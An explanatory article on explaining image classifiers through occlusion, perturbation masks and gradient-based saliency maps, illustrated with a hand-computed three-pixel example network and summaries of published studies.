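# Sensitivity analysis and deconvolutional networks as ways to explain image classifiers

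## Image classifiers and the question of which pixels matter

Sensitivity analysis and deconvolutional networks are two ways of explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label such as "dog" or "sports car". Both usually produce a heatmap, which scores each pixel's relevance to the output. Two papers from 2013 shaped both methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected activity from inside a classifier back onto the picture, and also covered parts of photographs with a grey square to see how the output changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

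Researchers now call this kind of work feature attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) defines it as asking which parts of the input were most responsible for a prediction, but "responsible" can mean several things. Access to the classifier's program doesn't settle the question, because anyone with a copy can print out the millions of numbers in it, but few have an obvious meaning on their own.

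### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In the usual format a greyscale pixel is one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three, for red, green and blue. Zeiler and Fergus's network took in crops of 224 by 224 pixels in colour, or 150,528 numbers. They first subtracted from each pixel its average over all the images, so a zero at the input stood for an average value and not for black. (This matters to anyone who wants to "blank out" a pixel and has to decide what blank means.)

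The network then applies a series of layers, including the convolutional layers that give this type of network its name. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies every weight in a filter by the pixel value underneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, note that each output depends on only a few inputs and that convolution uses the same weights at every position. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network had 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels across three colours, so each filter had 147 weights. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative ones on its right gives a large sum wherever the image is brighter on the left, so it detects one kind of edge. Filters are learned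 in training rather than designed by hand, and according to Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, those in the first layer often end up detecting edges and blobs.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows the convolution. It passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, stacking layers would be pointless, because a chain of linear layers collapses into a single linear layer. The ReLU also makes it hard to tell which pixels matter. In a purely linear classifier, each pixel would have the same weight for a given class in every image, and one could read these weights off directly. With ReLUs, the image determines which units are on, so the effective weight of a pixel changes from image to image.

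Max pooling shrinks the feature maps by dividing each one into small regions and keeping only the largest value from each. For example, a region with the values 1, 5, 0 and 2 becomes a 5. This makes the output a little less dependent on exactly where a feature sits, but pooling also discards the smaller values and the position of the largest one.

Zeiler and Fergus stacked five convolutional layers, with ReLUs throughout and pooling after some of them. This stack output 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers, which fed into fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below, with no sliding filter. The last such layer outputs one number per class, the class score (many authors call it a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. They trained the network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000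 classes, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card.

That was the state of the art in 2013. Many of today's large vision models are transformers, which start by cutting the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide (Li, Qi and colleagues, *Weighted Reverse Convolution for Feature Upsampling*, 2026). A transformer that classifies images still ends in class scores, so one can still ask which pixels matter, but the methods were developed for convolutional networks and some of them depend on the parts described above.

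### A network small enough to compute by hand

To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses a small network with three hidden units and two classes. Its input is an image of three pixels in a row, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with the values 3, 1 and 2.

| Quantity | Rule | Value for the image (3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) | 2 |
| Unit B | ReLU($x_3 - x_2$) | 1 |
| Unit C | ReLU($x_2 - x_1$) | 0 |
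| Score of class 1 | $2A - B + C$ | 3 |
| Score of class 2 | $A - 3B + 2C$ | −1 |
| Probability of class 1 | softmax of the two scores | 0.982 |

Unit A is on when the first pixel is brighter than the second, and C is on when the second is brighter than the first, so the two are never on together. B is on when the third pixel is brighter than the second. B and C apply the same filter, with weights (−1, 1), at two positions, and A applies the reverse filter, (1, −1), at the first position. The network is therefore a small convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, without pooling.

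### Score, probability and accuracy

Softmax raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. For a class $c$ with score $S_c$, the probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. In the example network $e^3$ is 20.09 and $e^{-1}$ is 0.37, and 20.09 divided by 20.45 gives 0.982. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score is also the class with the highest probability. *Tangma* (2025), a paper on a new activation function, relies on this to predict labels without computing probabilities at all.

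Score and probability are interchangeable for choosing a label but not for explaining one. The probability depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 103 and 99 would give the same 0.982. A class's score and probability can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the third pixel of the example image goes from 2 to 3. Unit B rises from 1 to 2, the score of class 1 falls from 3 to 2, and the score of class 2 falls further, from −1 to −4. The probability of class 1 therefore rises to 0.998. The change counts against class 1 when measured by its score but in its favour when measured by its probability.

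When Simonyan and colleagues searched for artificial images that would represent a class as strongly as possible, they maximised the class score rather than the probability, because lowering the scores of other classes also raises the probability but has little to do with the class of interest. They tried maximising the probability too, and the images were less striking. Zeiler and Fergus, however, tracked the probability of the correct class in their grey-square experiments. Two heatmaps of the same photograph can therefore differ just because one researcher used the score and the other used the probability.

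Accuracy, by contrast, describes a classifier's record over a whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues reported that their network's top-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation photographs, and that the correct class was not among the top five for 17.7%. These were good results for a single network in 2013, though later networks have since beaten them. Such figures don't describe how a network handles any particular photograph. They are also no use for measuring sensitivity, because a label either changes or doesn't, and a slight change to any pixel of the example image leaves the label at class 1. Birchfield describes accuracy as flat almost everywhere, with no useful gradient.

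A classifier can also be accurate for bad reasons. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square to the top-left corner of every automobile picture in the training set. The network classified 98.0% of test pictures correctly when the test set was marked in the same way, but only 63.0% when it was not. The first figure alone would have made the network look excellent. To find out that it depended on the corner, someone had to know which pixels to remove or have a method for finding them.

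### Derivatives and backpropagation

The derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly. If the second pixel of the example image rises from 1 to 1.1, A falls to 1.9, B falls to 0.9 and C stays at 0, so the score of class 1 becomes 3.8 − 0.9 = 2.9. The score falls by 0.1 when the pixel rises by 0.1, so the derivative is −1. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixels.

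Nudging the inputs one at a time would be slow for a real photograph, with 150,528 separate runs of the network. Backpropagation gets every derivative in one sweep, from the score back to the image. For the score of class 1 in the example network it goes like this:

- The sweep starts with the effect of each hidden unit on the score. These are just the output weights: 2 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C.
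- At the ReLUs, units that are on keep their number and units that are off get a zero, because a slight change in the pixels would leave them off. C's 1 becomes 0.
- To reach a pixel, one multiplies each unit's number by the weight of that pixel in the unit, and adds the results. The second pixel has a weight of −1 in both A and B, which gives 2 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) = −1.

Backpropagation passes a signal backward from layer to layer. Each step multiplies the signal by either the transpose of a weight matrix or the derivative of an activation function, and Birchfield notes that backpropagation involves nothing more, however many layers the network has. A max-pooling layer sends the signal to the position that held the largest value, since the other positions had no influence on the output. Nudging a value slightly and measuring the change in the output remains a standard check on the calculus.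 In Birchfield's test on a single-neuron classifier, the two methods agreed to about one part in a billion.

The sweep takes little computation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) states that, for a single output such as one class score, it takes less than six times as much computation as running the function once, and typically two to three times as much, regardless of the number of inputs. It does need extra memory, because it uses intermediate values from the forward run. Training uses the same procedure to find the derivative of the network's error with respect to the weights, so that they can be adjusted. An explanation instead requires the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.

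However, a derivative describes how the score changes only near the current pixel values. As the second pixel of the example image rises from 1 to 2, the score of class 1 falls. Above 2, B is off and the score falls twice as fast, reaching zero when the pixel value is 3. Above 3, A is off, C turns on, and the score starts to rise again. A small change to a pixel can therefore affect the score differently from a large one.

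### What "deconvolution" and "saliency" mean here

In signal processing, deconvolution originally meant undoing a known convolution, for example recovering a sharp picture from a blurred one. Li and colleagues explain that in work on deep networks, the word often refers to transposed convolution. This is not a true inverse, so Dumoulin and Visin advise against calling it deconvolution.

A transposed convolution restores the shape of a convolution's input but generally not its values. One can write a convolution as a matrix with one row for each position of the filter, and a transposed convolution multiplies by the transpose of that matrix. For example, applying the filter (−1, 1) to the image (3, 1, 2) gives −2 and 1 before any ReLU. Multiplying these results by the transposed matrix gives (2, −3, 1), which has the same shape as the image but different values. No other procedure could recover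 the image from these two results alone, because (13, 11, 12) also gives −2 and 1.

*Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) presented a model that learned, without labels, to build up images from feature maps. It was named for the deconvolution problem that had to be solved to find the feature maps for a given image. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus kept the name for something simpler, a probe for an already trained classifier. Their deconvnet learns nothing and solves no inverse problem. Where the classifier applies its filters, the deconvnet applies the transposed versions, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

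The term "saliency" comes from the study of vision, where a saliency map records how conspicuous each part of a scene is. *Computational modelling of visual attention* (2001) reviews models in which such a map guides attention. Simonyan and colleagues used "saliency map" for a ranking of pixels by their influence on a class score, which describes the classifier rather than the viewer. A bright red ball might attract a viewer's attention and still have almost no effect on a network's score for "dog".

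### Four answers

Researchers have given four main answers to the question of which pixels matter, and all four still appear in the background material of recent papers such as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). The first is that a pixel matters if altering it lowers the classifier's output, which Zeiler and Fergus measured with their grey square. The second, proposed by Simonyan and colleagues, is that a pixel matters if the gradient of the class score is large there. The third is that the pixels that matter are the ones a deconvnet recovers by projecting a unit's activity back to the image. The fourth is that a pixel matters if it contributes a share of the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, assigns these shares by redistributing the score backward through the network to every pixel.

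## Relevance as the drop when a pixel is altered

One can test whether a pixel matters to a classifier by changing it, running the classifier again and measuring how far the output for the class falls. A fall means that the pixel supported the class, and a rise means that it counted against it. This approach has the advantage of defining what the relevance score means before anyone looks at a heatmap. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi complain in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that most methods lack such a definition, and that researchers justify the heatmaps afterwards, for instance by noting that they highlight the object.

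*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if two cases differ in only one circumstance and also in their outcome, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. Such pairs are hard to find outside a laboratory but easy to make for a classifier, because one can copy an image, edit one pixel and leave everything else, including the weights, unchanged. The conclusion is about the classifier, not the scene. If covering some grass lowers the score for "cow", the grass affected the score, whatever the connection between grass and cows.

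Anyone who doubts a result can check it by altering the same pixels again. The approach also needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, point out that one can therefore apply it to any classifier, compare the results across different types of classifier, and explain a group of classifiers that vote together.

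### Score, probability and accuracy

Write $x$ for the image and $x^{(i)}$ for the same image with pixel $i$ altered. For a class $c$ with score $S_c$ and probability $P_c$, the two drops are

$$\text{score drop}_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x^{(i)}), \qquad \text{probability drop}_i = P_c(x) - P_c(x^{(i)})$$

An accuracy drop needs a set of $N$ images $x_n$ with correct labels $y_n$. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$, then

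$$\text{accuracy drop}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big([\hat{y}(x_n)=y_n]-[\hat{y}(x_n^{(i)})=y_n]\Big)$$

where a square bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a single image this can only be 1, 0 or −1, and it will be 0 for nearly every pixel. Accuracy drops make sense for something that plays the same role in many images. The white corner square in Birchfield's pictures of automobiles was worth 35 percentage points by this measure. But a pixel at a fixed position might be part of a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so an average over photographs explains neither of them. A single image needs a score or a probability.

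Setting each pixel of the example network to 0 in turn gives these results:

| Pixel set to 0 | Image | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score drop | Probability of class 1 | Probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | −1 | | 0.982 | |
| First | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| Second | (3, 0, 2) | 4 | −3 | −1 | 0.999 | −0.017 |
| Third | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.881 | 0.101 |

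Both drops are for class 1. The predicted class is 1 in every row, so looking only at the label would suggest that no pixel matters. The first pixel supports class 1 and the second counts against it, by both score and probability.

The third pixel lowers the score of class 1 but raises its probability, because unit B lowers the score of class 2 more than that of class 1. Both measures are valid, but the score is suited to explaining the support for a class, and the probability to explaining the preference for it over the others.

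The same thing happens with photographs. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) used a picture of an elephant for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps based on scores looked much the same for all three, because any elephant has roughly the features each class requires. The heatmaps based on probabilities differed, and showed that the ears distinguished the top class from the other two.

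### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network used the object itself or its surroundings to classify a photograph. They slid a grey square across the photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the total activity in the feature map of the fifth convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

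One of the three published examples shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" falls sharply when the grey square covers the dog's face, but the label doesn't change for most other positions. When the face is covered and the ball is in view, the label becomes "tennis ball". This new label is correct for something else in the picture, so it is unlikely that the square merely disrupted the network's processing.

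In the second example, the strongest feature map responds to text on the side of a car, but the probability is most sensitive to the wheel. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, gives the class as "car wheel", in which case the network was relying on the right part of the image. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature map would have guessed that the text mattered most. In the third photograph, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map picks out faces, while the classifier is sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier's use of many feature maps, which means the most active one needn't be the most important for a given class.

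Bau says these results were very surprising at the time because it was far from clear that a "dog" classifier would depend on such a small part of an image. Three photographs are enough to establish that a network can rely on such a small part, but not how often this happens.

Zeiler and Fergus also used covering to study the inside of the network. They took five frontal pictures of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and checked whether the features changed in the same direction across the pictures. In the fifth layer, their measure of disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random patches. By the seventh layer the gap had almost closed (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073), perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. Five dogs is a small sample, but the experiment shows that one can measure a drop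 at any point in a network, not just at the output.

### How much to alter, and what to put there

When a square covers many pixels, the drop applies to the whole square. To get a number for each pixel, researchers often average the drops for all the squares that contain it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does this with a 5 by 5 window and drops in probability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) instead centres squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel, sets their contents to zero and averages the three score drops.

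The size of the patch affects the measured relevance as well as the sharpness of the heatmap. Setting the first two pixels of the example image to 0 together gives (0, 0, 2) and lowers the score of class 1 by 5, to −2. Setting them to 0 separately gave drops of 3 and −1, which add up to only 2. The network compares neighbouring pixels, so the effect of altering one depends on whether the other has also been altered.

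Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing a single pixel from a photograph had any measurable effect, but the resulting pattern of positive and negative pixels was hard to interpret. They found that windows of 10 by 10 pixels were a good compromise, while much larger ones blurred the heatmaps. They also report that the results for different window sizes aren't simply averages of one another, which fits the arithmetic above.

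The other choice is what to put in place of the original pixels. An ordinary image classifier needs a number at every position, so "removing" a pixel really means replacing it. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, write three common replacements in terms of a mask $m$, which is 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where the replacement is complete. For a pixel at position $u$:

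- **Constant colour:** the new value is $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is an average colour.
- **Noise:** the formula is the same, with a random number for each pixel instead of $\mu$.
- **Blur:** the new value is a weighted average of the pixels around $u$, taken over a wider area as $m(u)$ gets smaller.

The choice of replacement value can reverse whether a pixel counts for or against a class. If each pixel in the example image is replaced with the image's average, 2, instead of 0, the score drops for class 1 are 2, 1 and 0 instead of 3, −1 and −1. The second pixel now counts in favour of class 1. The third gets no relevance because its value was already 2, just as covering a grey object with a grey square can't reveal the object's importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method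 is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the heatmap.

None of the simple replacements is clearly neutral. Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. Noise may not work as intended. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, clipping the noisy pixel values to a fixed range mostly set darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that black patches, random noise and pasted backgrounds can distort the meaning of an image. Its method combines blurring, mean colour and a low-frequency version of the image, because using just one of the milder replacements often weakened the evidence too much or too little.

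The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between explanation methods. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching from blur to mean colour changed the ranking of several heatmap methods. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from either ranking, though, since neither replacement reliably separated the methods on that task.

### Averaging over many replacements

Instead of settling on one replacement, one can average over many. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed this in 2008 for classifiers in general. They defined the relevance of a feature as the difference between the probability of a class when the feature is known and the probability when it is unknown. Few classifiers accept "unknown" as an input, and retraining a large network without each pixel in turn is infeasible. They therefore simulated ignorance by trying out the possible values $v$ of the feature and weighting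 each result by how common that value is:

$$P(c \mid x \text{ without } i) \approx \sum_v p(v)\, P(c \mid x \text{ with } x_i = v)$$

Suppose the third pixel of the example image is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities of class 1 for these values are 0.881, 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998, which average 0.935. The probability drop is 0.047, less than half the drop when 0 was the only replacement.

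They also proposed comparing odds, the probability of the class divided by one minus that probability. The "weight of evidence" is the fall in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. With 0 as the replacement, the three pixels of the example get 4.33, −4.33 and 2.89. By this measure the second pixel is as important as the first, with the opposite sign, although its probability drop was only −0.017. A probability that starts at 0.982 can hardly rise, so when a classifier is confident, probability drops understate the effect of pixels that were lowering the probability.

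Zintgraf and colleagues adapted this method to photographs and called it prediction difference analysis. They altered patches instead of single pixels, and drew the replacements from a statistical model of which pixel values were plausible given the surrounding ones. For each 10 by 10 patch, the model used the border of a 14 by 14 patch around it to produce ten fillings, and they averaged the classifier's output over the ten. These fillings gave heatmaps that concentrated more closely on the object than did fillings copied from the same position in other photographs. They also extended the method to units inside the network.

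In a picture of a cockatoo, the signs showed that the bird's face supported the class "cockatoo" but parts of its body counted against it. The second-highest class was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues think the network most likely took the white body as evidence for that class. This is a reasonable guess, which they could have tested by computing the heatmap for "white wolf" too.

With plausible filling, a pixel gets a high value only if it both affects the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. If the neighbours predict it well, the fillings will look like the original and the drop will be close to zero, however heavily the network relies on that pixel. Zintgraf and colleagues see this as an advantage because such pixels are redundant, but it means the heatmap partly reflects how predictable photographs are, as well as how the classifier works.

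### Learning which region to remove

A square window can only find regions that a square fits. Fong and Vedaldi let an optimisation procedure find the shape. In their "deletion game", the aim is to remove as little of the image as possible while making the probability of the class collapse:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + P_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

Here $\Phi(x;m)$ is the image after applying the mask, $\lVert 1-m \rVert_1$ is the total amount the mask removes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly removing more is penalized. The procedure adjusts the mask over 300 small steps. There is also a "preservation game", where the goal is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the probability high.

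In one photograph, the learned mask lowered the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007. In another, which the network classified as "chocolate sauce" with a probability of 0.610, the mask picked out a spoon. When Fong and Vedaldi checked this by hand, blurring a box around the sauce-filled jar lowered the probability to 0.351, but blurring one around the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They also looked at some of the chocolate sauce images in the dataset, which appeared to contain more spoons than jars. I think this example supports defining relevance by intervention, because the result was unexpected and two further edits were enough to check it.

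Without further constraints, however, the procedure can produce masks that lower the probability of the right class without removing the object. On a picture of an espresso, an early version of the mask added structured swirls along the rim of the cup. On a picture of a maypole, it left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both changes reduced the probability to 0.0000. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalised jagged shapes and shifted the mask slightly at random during the search. They then applied simplified versions of the masks to 5,000 photographs, using constant colour and noise as well as the blur they had used for learning. The probabilities fell quickly with all three, which is fairly strong evidence that the masks covered regions that mattered to the classifier, and not just places where blurring happened to have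 an odd effect.

Fong and colleagues later criticised the formula because it adds up the classifier's output, the size of the mask and the roughness of its outline, which have no common unit. Different weights therefore give different masks, and there's no clear way to compare them. Their alternative fixes the area in advance, for example at 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, and finds the smooth mask of that size that preserves the highest score. One can then look for the smallest area that keeps the score at its original level. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough to score higher than the whole photograph. Unlike the grey square, both kinds of mask require access to the inside of the classifier, because the search for them uses gradients.

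### Redundant pixels

If two parts of an image each suffice for the classification, removing only one of them does not change the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the expression is still certain to be true. Removing one value at a time therefore makes both look irrelevant, even though the answer depends only on them.

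Gu and Tresp found this in real classifiers in 2019. They removed one zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras. In AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, the probability of "zebra" stayed at 0.9999. The largest fall among the five networks they tested was from 0.9805 to 0.9711. Removing parts of the body had similarly little effect. Measuring the change in scores instead of probabilities didn't always help.

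One reply is that a drop of zero is correct, and useful to know, because the classifier didn't need the head. But it doesn't follow that the classifier made no use of the head. I find this a convincing defence of the measurement, but it limits what the measurement is good for, since a heatmap that is blank over both zebras is a poor guide to which pixels matter.

Another reply is to remove several features together. A learned mask can cover both zebras at once, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko go further by considering every subset of features. For "1 OR 1", knowing either value makes the answer certain, while with both hidden the chance of "true" is 3/4. Together the two values add the missing 1/4, so each gets 1/8. This is an instance of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, which averages the difference a feature makes over all the orders in which the features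 could be added. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as computing one term of this average, the one in which all the other features are already present. For the example network, with 0 standing for a missing pixel, the Shapley values for the score of class 1 are 4.5, 0 and −1.5. The second pixel gets zero because it raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others.

Gu and Tresp suggest a solution that takes less computation. It shows the classifier one patch at a time, enlarged to the full size of the image, and calculates each patch's relevance from the results. In a toy case with two redundant features and one irrelevant one, this gives the desired relevances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But it requires a classifier that handles changes of position and scale well, and Gu and Tresp acknowledge that it is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

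### Altered images are unlike the training images

A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs may behave strangely when a grey square covers part of the image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, warns that a drop in the score may come from the strangeness of the altered image and not from the importance of the missing pixels. The concern is greater for medical images than for photographs of dogs, because the classifier has to detect subtle patterns that any replacement can easily distort. The maypole and espresso examples show how severe the problem can be when an optimiser searches for strange inputs. Sliding a square across the image regardless of the result is less likely to produce such an input, though it's hard to say how much less likely.

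The most direct remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible content. Besides the model that Zintgraf and colleagues used, researchers have used image generators, and *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes noise for each image so that the altered version stays as close as possible to the data the classifier was trained on. However, a good filling can restore the evidence it was meant to replace. Conversely, Covert and colleagues point out that when replacements follow the statistics of the data, a feature can appear important even if the model doesn't use it, because knowing the feature changes what one expects of the others.

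Another option is to train the classifier with missing pixels from the start, so that it learns to treat blanks as missing information. This works for new classifiers, but retraining an existing one means explaining a somewhat different classifier. I think the most practical option is to try several replacements and check whether they agree, as *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* does. If grey, blur and noise all lower the score, their shared explanation is the loss of the original pixels, but a drop that appears with only one of them may come from the replacement itself.

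### The number of runs

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so altering each pixel once takes 50,176 runs of the classifier, plus one for the original. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) puts the time at up to several hours per image. Averaging over several replacements multiplies the number of runs. Sliding a 10 by 10 patch over every position, with ten replacements at each, would take 462,250 runs. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

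Faster hardware has reduced the computation time, but the method is still slow. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* reports about two hours per image for 60 networks, or two minutes per network. This was too slow for one of the planned comparisons, so the study skipped that comparison for this method.

The computation is usually manageable for a single image. The runs don't depend on each other, so many can run at the same time. Altering patches instead of single pixels reduces the number of runs, and a grid of non-overlapping 16-by-16-pixel squares needs only 196. Fong and Vedaldi's masks take 300 steps. Sarpong and Commey also describe RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was visible.

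Redundancy makes heavy computation much harder to avoid. If two pixels can substitute for each other, detecting their relevance requires altering both together, and a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs and far more groups of three. Any practical version of the method has to leave out nearly all combinations, so a researcher must decide in advance which ones to try. For small changes to single pixels, however, the gradient approximates the effect of every change in a single backward pass.

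## Relevance as the gradient of the class score

If relevance means the gradient of the class score, a pixel is relevant when the score is sensitive to small changes from the pixel's current value, whether or not blanking it out would lower the score. Engineers call the general technique sensitivity analysis, and they were using it on small neural networks about twenty years before anyone applied it to large photograph classifiers.

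### Sensitivity analysis before 2013

The early work used derivatives to make networks smaller. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, wanted to leave out measurements that made no difference to a model. Working with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, Zurada computed the derivative of every output $o_k$ with respect to every input $x_i$. For a network with one hidden layer, this is

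$$\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x_i} = o'_k \sum_j w_{kj}\, y'_j\, v_{ji}$$

where $v_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $y'_j$ and $o'_k$ are the slopes of their activation functions. In the example network the output slope is 1 and each ReLU has a slope of 1 or 0, so the formula is just the backward sweep written out in one line.

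The derivatives depend on the input values, so they differ between training examples. Zurada and the two co-authors averaged them over the whole dataset because they needed a single decision on whether to keep each input. They took squares or absolute values first, so that positive and negative derivatives wouldn't cancel. In one test, the outputs depended on only three of four inputs. The fourth had a low average sensitivity, and the network trained faster without it and reached the same accuracy. When they instead removed an input that the method said to keep, the error stuck at about 0.25, against a target of 0.001.

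The ranking was less accurate in a second test, which used 20 inputs and noisy data. Two inputs with a weak influence ranked below some with none. The derivatives describe which inputs a trained network responds to, and these can differ from the inputs the data depend on.

In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) displayed the saliency of a network's inputs as an image. They took the word "saliency" from research on pruning network weights rather than from the study of vision. Their network used 64 brain scans of eight people making eye movements at different rates, and predicted the rate from the scan. They defined the saliency of a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as the change in the network's training error after removing that voxel and retraining. Retraining for each of the 34,863 voxels was impractical, so they estimated the change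 from derivatives of the error instead. The most salient region was the visual cortex, which agreed with other analyses of the same scans.

Mørch and colleagues used the derivative to approximate the effect of removing a voxel, and they checked the approximation. Maps from first derivatives alone looked almost identical to maps made by removing each voxel without retraining the network, and the match improved as the number of voxels grew. That makes sense if each voxel in a large, highly correlated scan carries little of the signal, since removing it is then a small change. However, they produced one map for each trained network and none for individual scans.

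Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, kept the variation that Zurada had averaged away. They defined the explanation of a single case $x_0$ as the gradient of the class probability at that case,

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x=x_0}$$

and they kept the signs. A positive entry means that a slight increase in that feature would make the class more probable.

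One of their examples used handwritten twos and eights, 16 by 16 pixels each. The classifier, a support vector machine, didn't output probabilities, so they fitted a second classifier that did. The two disagreed on only 2% of the test digits. For some twos, the gradient marked the missing strokes that would complete an eight. Changing the images along the gradient made them look increasingly like eights. This didn't work for every digit, and the gradients were less distinct on test digits than on training digits.

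They had better evidence from chemistry, where they could compare the gradients with existing knowledge. Their classifier predicted whether a compound causes mutations from the counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The gradients for individual compounds also showed an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Substructures called epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not in steroids, where their gradient was close to zero.

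### From a linear classifier to a deep one

Simonyan and colleagues cite this work, and their own argument starts from a classifier simple enough for its weights to serve as the explanation. Write the image as a list of pixel values $I$. A linear classifier computes

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of a pixel's weight as its importance for class $c$. This assumes that the inputs share a scale, because a weight of 2 on a length in metres means something different from a weight of 2 on a length in millimetres. Zurada had to rescale measurements for this reason. Pixels all use the same range of values, so the assumption is less troublesome for images.

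A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. But near a particular image $I_0$, one can approximate its score by the first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function with the same value and the same slopes at that point:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the weights. For class 1 of the example network at the image (3, 1, 2), the gradient is (2, −1, −1) and the constant is 0, so the approximation is $2x_1 - x_2 - x_3$, which equals the network's score for any image in which A and B are on and C is off.

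Simonyan and colleagues also describe the gradient as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They expected those pixels to lie on the object, but the Taylor expansion doesn't guarantee this, because it describes the network's function and contains no information about where objects are.

### Computing the map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a class. Simonyan and colleagues used the one with the highest score, but any class will do.
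2. Run the network forward on the image and store the intermediate values.
3. Set the backward signal to 1 at the chosen class score and 0 at all the others, and run it back to the pixels once.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
5. In a colour image, give each pixel the largest of its three values.

For the example network, the gradient map is (2, 1, 1). Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of a photograph and averaged the maps.

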